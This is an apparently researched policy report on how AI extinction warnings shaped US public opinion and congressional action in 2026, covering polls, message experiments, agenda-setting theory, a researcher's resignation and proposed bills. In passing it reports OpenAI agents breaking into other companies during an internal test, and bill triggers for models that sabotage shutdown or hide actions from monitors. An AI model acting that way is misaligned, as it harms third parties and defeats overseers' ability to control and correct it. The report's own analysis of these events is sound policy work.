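In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity and that its development should slow down. It is hard to tell how much the warnings in the news that month affected these results, because many Americans already held these views and support for halting AI development ranged from 30 to 68 percent depending on what the pollster asked. Experiments can better isolate the effect of a warning, but the largest ones date from 2024, when few people had heard of an AI agent.

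### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Critics such as Bareis and colleagues worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which researchers call the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

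Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people respond this way. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people from the survey platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, writing them down before collecting data so that they couldn't choose convenient ones afterwards.

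Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with the opening text of each story. One group's headlines were all about existential threats from AI, another's were about its immediate dangers, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

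The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses tested. Without the adjustment, three or four would have passed the usual 5 percent test by luck even if the headlines did nothing.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
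| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would matter | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

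The existential headlines made catastrophe seem a little more possible. The effect of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a step on the five-point scale and nobody else moving. Ratings of immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in May, which only just missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger June experiment, so it was probably noise. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

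This is good evidence against the idea that extinction stories make people care less about present harms. But a participant who gives extinction a higher rating doesn't have to give bias a lower one, and the worry about distraction is mostly about limited resources, such as money and legislators' time. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which does force a trade-off, but they based their verdict on the ratings. They also measured support for AI policy and whether people would sign a petition, but the article doesn't report whether the headlines changed either.

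*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is about right to treat the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and to leave open whether extinction warnings have changed institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A researcher could study this by comparing, say, how regulators divided their staff between bias and catastrophic risk before and after 2023. Even then, it would be hard to attribute a change to the warnings, because ChatGPT could also have redirected regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the related claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, and suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased both.

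### Jobs and children against extinction

Some campaigners think extinction warnings also fail to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly.

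The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling, or best-worst choice. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that people saw 1,000 times, picked as most compelling 350 times and picked as least compelling 150 times would score 0.20. Random picking would give a score of about zero. Unlike a rating scale, this method prevents people from calling everything important. With this many respondents, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

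The scores are only relative. Somebody who sees four alarming messages still has to reject one, and one message would finish last even if all 18 worked. The test had no control group, so it can't show whether extinction messages affect people at all. Roniger's experiment suggests they can, since all three of her articles about catastrophe raised support for a federal agency. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can also lower the whole theme's score. One line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, which would otherwise have been about zero.

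The four authors work in advocacy and policy, two at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand AI rules, and the result suits the strategy they recommend. But they also say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope for the opposite result.

Their strategy matters to anyone who worries about state power. They hope that laws passed in response to familiar harms, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, will include testing before release, audits and liability, which could then be used against catastrophic risks too. They admit that the campaign might instead stall at age limits for chatbots. But if it works, stories about children could expand state authority more than warnings about extinction, and critics who watch only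 for apocalyptic language would miss the change.

It is uncertain whether their ranking still held after September 2026. Finding out would require repeating the test, since ordinary polls are a poor substitute. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a late-September survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Concern about jobs therefore no longer clearly exceeds concern about loss of control, at least when people can rate both highly.

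People still seem to fear other people more than machines when they have to choose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. An extinction message might therefore still lose to a more familiar one, though probably by less than it did in 2025. The paper on the message test argued that people struggle to engage with a danger that has no precedent. OpenAI's agents have since broken into other companies, which is a partial precedent. If the paper's argument is right, warnings about loss of control should now be more persuasive.

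### When the audience selects itself

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey that suggests a warning can change minds quickly. About 180 people attended a talk in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 completed the survey both before and after it. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50 to 70 percent.

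That exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent, and 61 percent of them chose the same range both times. The average rose by only about 6 points. Most of the movement came from people newer to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates, while none of the 10 self-described experts did. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, is one of the study's two authors, and attendees who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree.

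The survey is more useful for showing how much results depend on who is asked. Like two earlier surveys, it asked people whether they agreed with the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Before the talk, 93 percent of the attendees agreed, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the undergraduates answered after the national poll and agreed much less, which suggests that the choice of respondents can affect the result more than a year of warnings does.

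### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks around Coxon's resignation on September 8. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the Sanders-Casar bill, and Common Dreams reported the results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a survey that Politico commissioned from the London firm Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll the network conducted with YouGov. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

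| Poll | Date | Sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Released September 9 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator has rules, and to ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico and Public First | September 13 to 15 | 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough" and should pause to reduce risks, or should continue because of its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
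| CBS News and YouGov | September 16 to 18 | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop development | Slow it, but not stop it |
| AP-NORC | September 24 to 28 | Adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30 | 1,202 adults | Four options for pace, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

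In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That includes 17 percent who thought it almost certain, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Another 15 percent considered the risk very low, 7 percent saw none and 15 percent couldn't answer, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* (2026).

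Quinnipiac got a higher figure, 73 percent, by asking whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can more easily say yes to this because "could potentially" includes even remote possibilities. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still be very concerned about it, as people are about plane crashes.

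Another YouGov result is a reason to distrust small differences between such figures. In a survey from early 2026, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't name AI. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI, but they evidently don't answer that way, probably because naming AI brings the danger to mind. In the same survey, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

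Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that 45 to 51 percent of respondents in each country supported a pause, and 55 to 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Because support varied so little between countries, American politics alone can't explain it.

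### Why one poll found 48 percent and another 68

The Politico and Data for Progress results are hard to reconcile if you take them literally. Anyone who supports the Sanders-Casar bill supports a pause in advanced AI, so the pause alone should be at least as popular as the bill, but it was 20 points less popular.

The results differ partly because Public First interviewed adults in general, while Data for Progress interviewed likely voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico results by how people voted in 2024. Among Harris voters, 58 percent favored a pause and 28 percent wanted to continue. Among Trump voters, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. The two candidates won nearly equal shares of the vote, so averaging the two groups gives a fair estimate for all voters, with 51 percent for a pause and 34 percent for continuing. That reduces the gap from 20 points to 17.

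People without an opinion also account for some of the gap. In the Politico poll, 22 percent of adults didn't choose either side, while 7 percent of the Data for Progress sample neither supported nor opposed the bill. Among those who took a side, support for a pause among voters is 51 ÷ (51 + 34), or 60 percent, and support for the bill is 68 ÷ (68 + 25), or 73 percent, which leaves a gap of 13 points.

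Wording could easily explain the rest of the difference. Public First asked people to weigh the pause against the benefits of advanced AI. Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding plan when the pollster doesn't describe an alternative. The pauses themselves also differed. The bill's pause ends once a regulator has rules in place. Supporting Public First's pause meant agreeing that AI is already "good enough", which someone who wants better AI in a few years might reject.

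Timing probably doesn't explain the difference between the two polls. Data for Progress published its results the day after Coxon resigned, so it probably did most of its interviews before he resigned. If his warning had raised support for a pause, the later Politico poll should have found more support than Data for Progress did.

Quinnipiac's result shows how much support for stopping AI depends on the options a poll offers. When people could choose to slow AI down, only 30 percent wanted to stop it until its safety could be evaluated. Supporters and opponents of the bill can therefore truthfully cite 68 percent and 30 percent, respectively. The more stable finding is that most people want AI to develop more slowly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent chose either stopping or slowing down.

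People can want slower AI development without supporting a particular law. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed this. The support is more impressive because the question mentions a drawback. The public seems much more united behind mandatory tests (level 3 of state authority) than behind a prohibition (level 4).

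### Did opinion change after September 8?

A pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and after the September warnings to measure their effect. But Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, and that comparable data over many years is rare.

Quinnipiac asked Americans an identically worded question in March and September about whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March, even though the OpenAI break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation had all happened in between. These events could still have affected beliefs about catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did raise ratings of existential harm more reliably than ratings of immediate harm.

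YouGov has asked for years how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In November 2023, 43 percent of Americans were very concerned (18 percent) or somewhat concerned (25 percent), according to YouGov (2023). A survey about a year later, with almost the same wording, found 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov then recorded a rise during 2025. Concern had fallen and recovered well before the warnings of 2026.

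YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could hear the same scientists, so the warnings alone don't explain the split well. People may have been following their politicians, since Trump dismissed the danger while Sanders campaigned on it. YouGov published these figures in mid-September, and some or all of the interviews may predate Coxon's post.

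Polls show some sign of a quick reaction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported another survey, from September 18 to 21, in which 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also described growing worry in Britain after that week's warnings. The warnings probably had some effect, but the polls don't separate it from the effect of the incidents that prompted them.

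Other kinds of concern were clearly high before September:

- In January, 59 percent of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, 71 percent of Americans said the same to YouGov, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported. AP-NORC's 64 percent in late September lies between the two. These are different pollsters, so the order doesn't show a rise or a fall, but it gives no hint of a jump.
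- In June, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Gallup (2026) found a similar increase, from 73 percent in 2025 to 79 percent.

AP-NORC finished its interviews on September 28, less than three weeks after Coxon resigned. That is too soon to tell whether any extra concern lasted.

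### Concern and priority

The clearest measurement of how much AI matters to voters comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues.

Few voters belonged to both groups. Jain reports that 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and did rank AI as a top issue. More than nine in ten of the people who expected extinction therefore cared more about at least two other issues. Most of the 6 percent who ranked AI near the top did not expect extinction, and presumably ranked it there for other reasons.

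It may be unfair to say these voters don't care. They might expect extinction to be a hundred years away, or think that no politician can prevent it. This makes little difference to a legislator, because either way they are unlikely to base their vote on the issue.

In the June 2025 survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The salience of AI may have risen since, but the September findings are about AI alone and don't show how people would rank it against prices or health care.

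AI entered the 2026 midterm campaign largely through data centers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about 60 percent supported limits on new data centers, with similar support across parties. Respondents were concerned about water supplies and electricity prices. Such limits would be a use of state authority and would slow AI down, but voters can want them without having heard any warning about superintelligence.

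### Trust in the government that would enforce the rules

Most Americans who want AI rules don't trust the government to write them. In the Fox News survey, 36 percent were confident in January 2026 that the federal government could properly regulate AI, down from 39 percent in 2023. Confidence was low in both years, which matters more than the three-point drop. A change that size is small for a poll, although RealClearPolling presents it as a growing loss of confidence.

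The AP-NORC results are similar. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but his opponents gained little from it. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet most people don't think these leaders are lying about the danger. About half of the Politico sample believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. People can believe that an executive is sincerely worried and still not want to leave the decision to them, and a sincere warning from someone building the technology is a fairly good reason not to.

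People may support regulation by a government they distrust because they consider companies a greater risk. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question about safety standards probably also raised support, because it let people imagine standards set by someone outside both the government and the AI labs. The 86 percent who said yes would not necessarily support letting a cabinet secretary shut down a model. A pollster who wanted to know whether AI warnings make people willing to expand the government's power would have to name the agency, describe its powers and say how long they would last.

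## How warnings reach legislators

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but Congress had passed no law to slow it by early December 2026. Legislators routinely ignore what voters say they want, and they sometimes act on issues that few voters have heard of. A warning can therefore persuade the public but have no effect in a legislature, or the reverse.

### Problems, proposals and politics

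John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the best-known account of why governments take up one issue and neglect another. Kingdon, a political scientist, drew on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on American health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that an issue has a serious chance of becoming law when three things come together:

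- **A problem.** Officials have to see a bad situation as something government should fix. A statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing program can persuade them.
- **A ready proposal.** Specialists inside and outside government draft ideas and revise them, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The ideas that survive look workable and affordable, and they suit the specialists' values.
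- **A favorable political moment.** This depends on the national mood, on pressure from organized groups and on who won the last election.

Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and he thought windows closed quickly. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem turns up. In his account the solution often exists before the problem, whereas in the usual picture officials notice a problem and then look for a solution.

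A warning about AI can persuade officials that there is a problem, and it may come with a proposal, but it rarely changes who controls the legislature.

### Events that change the agenda

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied when a sudden event changes what Congress discusses. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Officials therefore cannot manage the news before the public hears it.

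Birkland used testimony at congressional hearings to compare what people discussed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After each earthquake, an organized community of seismologists and engineers offered ideas for reducing the damage from the next one. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims, and interest in prevention faded with the cleanup. Oil spills show how much an existing proposal helps. Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months.

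OpenAI's break-in of July 2026 fits Birkland's definition well because it was sudden, harmed identifiable companies and suggested that worse could follow. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September fits less well, because a resignation by itself harms nobody. It served more as an interpretation of earlier events, and Coxon cited the break-in as a warning shot. AI resembles earthquakes more than hurricanes in having organized specialists who want prevention, although they disagree about what to do.

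### What legislators click on and what they support

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested how to get legislators interested in AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning six versions of the email. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank. Each type had one version that stressed economic and geopolitical competition and one that stressed social and ethical effects.

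Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and stories by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Legislators were as interested in emails about the ethics of AI as in those about competition, regardless of party. Offices responded more in better-staffed legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

"Engagement" meant clicking on a link to the story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative. If 5 in every 100 control offices had clicked (an invented figure), a 28 percent increase would bring that to 6.4, and a 34 percent increase to 6.7. A click takes a second, and a staff member may have made it. A legislator who opposes regulating AI has as much reason to read a fact sheet as one who supports it. Unlike a click, a vote is public and can turn colleagues, donors or voters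 against a legislator. The experiment therefore can't show whether a story about AI would win a legislator's vote.

Other experiments have measured legislators' public support, which is closer to a vote. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four of them, run between 2016 and 2018 with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators expert information about real bills. Public support meant cosponsoring a bill in one experiment and tweeting in favor of a program in the other three.

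The lobbyists' information had no detectable effect. In three of the experiments, legislators who received it were 1 to 3 percentage points less likely to support the bills than those who didn't, differences small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted support.

In one of these experiments, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature briefed some members in person on bills to help veterans, while a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same information to others. The veteran's briefings did not change support for the bills, but the staffer's raised it by more than 10 points in the raw figures. Two popular bills had by chance come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings, and after Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the gain was about 4 points.

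That result is the best reason to think the information was useful and that legislators discounted it because of who brought it. But it comes from one staffer in one state, and tweets are a weak test because hardly any legislators tweeted about these programs. The lobbyists also arrived after the bills were largely finished, and lobbying may matter more while a bill is being drafted.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. An email from outsiders can make legislators curious about AI, but getting them to take a public position seems to require a source they don't suspect of wanting something. People who warn about AI nearly always want something, which suggests that their warnings would have more effect if Congress employed more people who could check them.

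### How a shared worry becomes partisan

Party politics can also weaken a warning. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. At that stage, legislators in both parties shared a general concern about AI. In the survey, 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between parties, and 73 percent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, so the exact figures are unreliable.

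Jacobson and colleagues identified four things that can turn an issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. The survey shows how policy tools can divide the parties. Formal government regulation appealed to 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of building government expertise in AI.

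How supporters defined the problem affected a bill's chances in Idaho. In 2019 a Republican legislator proposed requiring proof that the software courts use to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. The bill barely got out of committee. After its supporters dropped the bias requirement and spoke only about transparency, the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously. In Illinois, Republican support varied with the policy tool. A 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI analyzed their video interviews had support from both parties, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made certain employers report the race of applicants.

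In 2021, a Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, insurers testified against it, and no academics testified. The following year, a stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics supported it. This fits the finding about the legislative staffer, but the two bills differed in too many ways to attribute the difference in votes to the witnesses alone.

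Warnings of extinction have an initial advantage with legislators because a machine that escapes human control is a new kind of problem, on which neither party had an established position. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that vagueness may be a useful strategy for getting regulation started, and "Pacing the Frontier" benefited from it in the same way. But to write a law, legislators have to specify who may order what, and the size of government then becomes the issue.

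### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams reprinted the thread in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

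According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not accuse either company of faking that work.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the risk and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, said that more senior people at AI companies tended to be more concerned, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and then published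 his essay on pacing.

Coxon's thread had nearly 76 million views within hours and 169 million by September 13. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) calculated that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. Views include repeat visits, so fewer than 169 million people saw the thread. We also cannot tell how much of the difference was due to Coxon's words, because he posted them after a summer of break-ins and his colleagues backed him within a day.

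The posts contained very little that a legislator could vote on. In Kingdon's terms, Coxon described a problem and left the policy proposal to others. He was hopeful about pacing agreements between American labs and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, but he named no bill or agency, and his closing appeal was to other researchers.

### The first week in Congress

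Three days after the resignation, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and a clear example of what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, called it "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill he had introduced in July.

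Some members were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This is only one legislator's view, but it points to a drawback of extreme warnings that polls of the public can't measure.

The Republicans who controlled both chambers gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had four days of work left before a six-week recess and the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said on September 13 that Congress should "act urgently" to slow AI down (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026), but a minority leader can't schedule a vote. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions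 and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar problem in August, when House Democrats could send OpenAI a list of questions but only Johnson could arrange for the heads of AI companies to testify under oath.

### What the bills would do

Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown. It applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing and that earn at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, including a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first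 tell a company to limit access or disable one capability. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

The power to order a shutdown belongs at level 5 of state authority, emergency command. This bill has a Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, which suggests that strong tools don't always split the parties. It probably helps that the bill covers few companies and that officials could order a shutdown only after something had gone wrong. Moran reacted cautiously to Coxon, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

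Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Adam Thierer, a co-author of *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, told the magazine that such a power was far more likely to be misused than to stop a cyberattack. He also feared that companies would do no more than meet the government's standard.

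The bill does fit the incident badly. It covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that drew attention to it. "Knee-jerk" may still be the wrong complaint, because such a detailed bill would be hard to write in two days. The sponsors had probably been working on it before the incident, which would also explain the poor fit.

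Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar released the details of their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23. The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Once the bill's pause ended, developers would need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face court-ordered dissolution, which the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

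Because nobody can recognize superintelligence until it exists, the sponsors' bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, modify their own functions or deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Taken literally, the deception criterion could cover chatbots already on sale, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted it.

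Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also campaigns about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". In Kingdon's model, that reservation is a bad sign for the bill because it comes from specialists who would be expected to support it.

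Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the less dramatic FRONTIER Act, a House bill on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in those areas.

### A committee for AI

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona responded to Coxon by proposing a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had privately suggested something similar to Democratic leaders. A select committee would spare Congress from dividing the subject among many committees, and it could hire its own staff. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked the idea because it could "do that work for me". If the legislative staffer's success in the veterans experiment applies here, this proposal could affect votes more than another open letter would.

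Forming a committee could be a way for legislators to appear active, since it gives them something to support when they can't agree on a law. Similarly, state committees on AI often recommended forming more committees.

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado revived the idea of a select committee on AI in November. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that he wrote to both candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen supported the proposal. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others made "no sense", and Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see the details. Sanders didn't endorse it either. Some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a select committee to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,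 2026). On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Schumer, who hadn't said whether he supported the proposal.

### After the midterms

The election on November 3 gave Democrats both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. According to Lau and colleagues, voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. In June, only 6 percent of voters had ranked AI among their top two issues, but the questions differ. Voters can say that any number of issues weighed heavily, and someone worried only about data centers' effect on electricity bills would have said yes to the exit poll question.

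The election more clearly helped the bills' sponsors. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on November 18, and Sanders was in line to chair a Senate committee. From January, Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a growing list of the technology investigations Democrats have promised. These investigations would use a power Congress already has, so they could put pressure on AI companies without a new law.

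The table shows where the main proposals stood in early December. Bills that haven't passed expire when the old Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

| Proposal | First public | Main power | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Emergency shutdown orders | In a House committee; Lieu wants a vote before January 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | Summer | Disclosure and audits | Trahan is rewriting it; Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes |
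| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 3 | Pause, approval and permanent ban | No vote; Sanders is still campaigning for it |
| Select committee | September | Hearings and staff | Undecided in both chambers |

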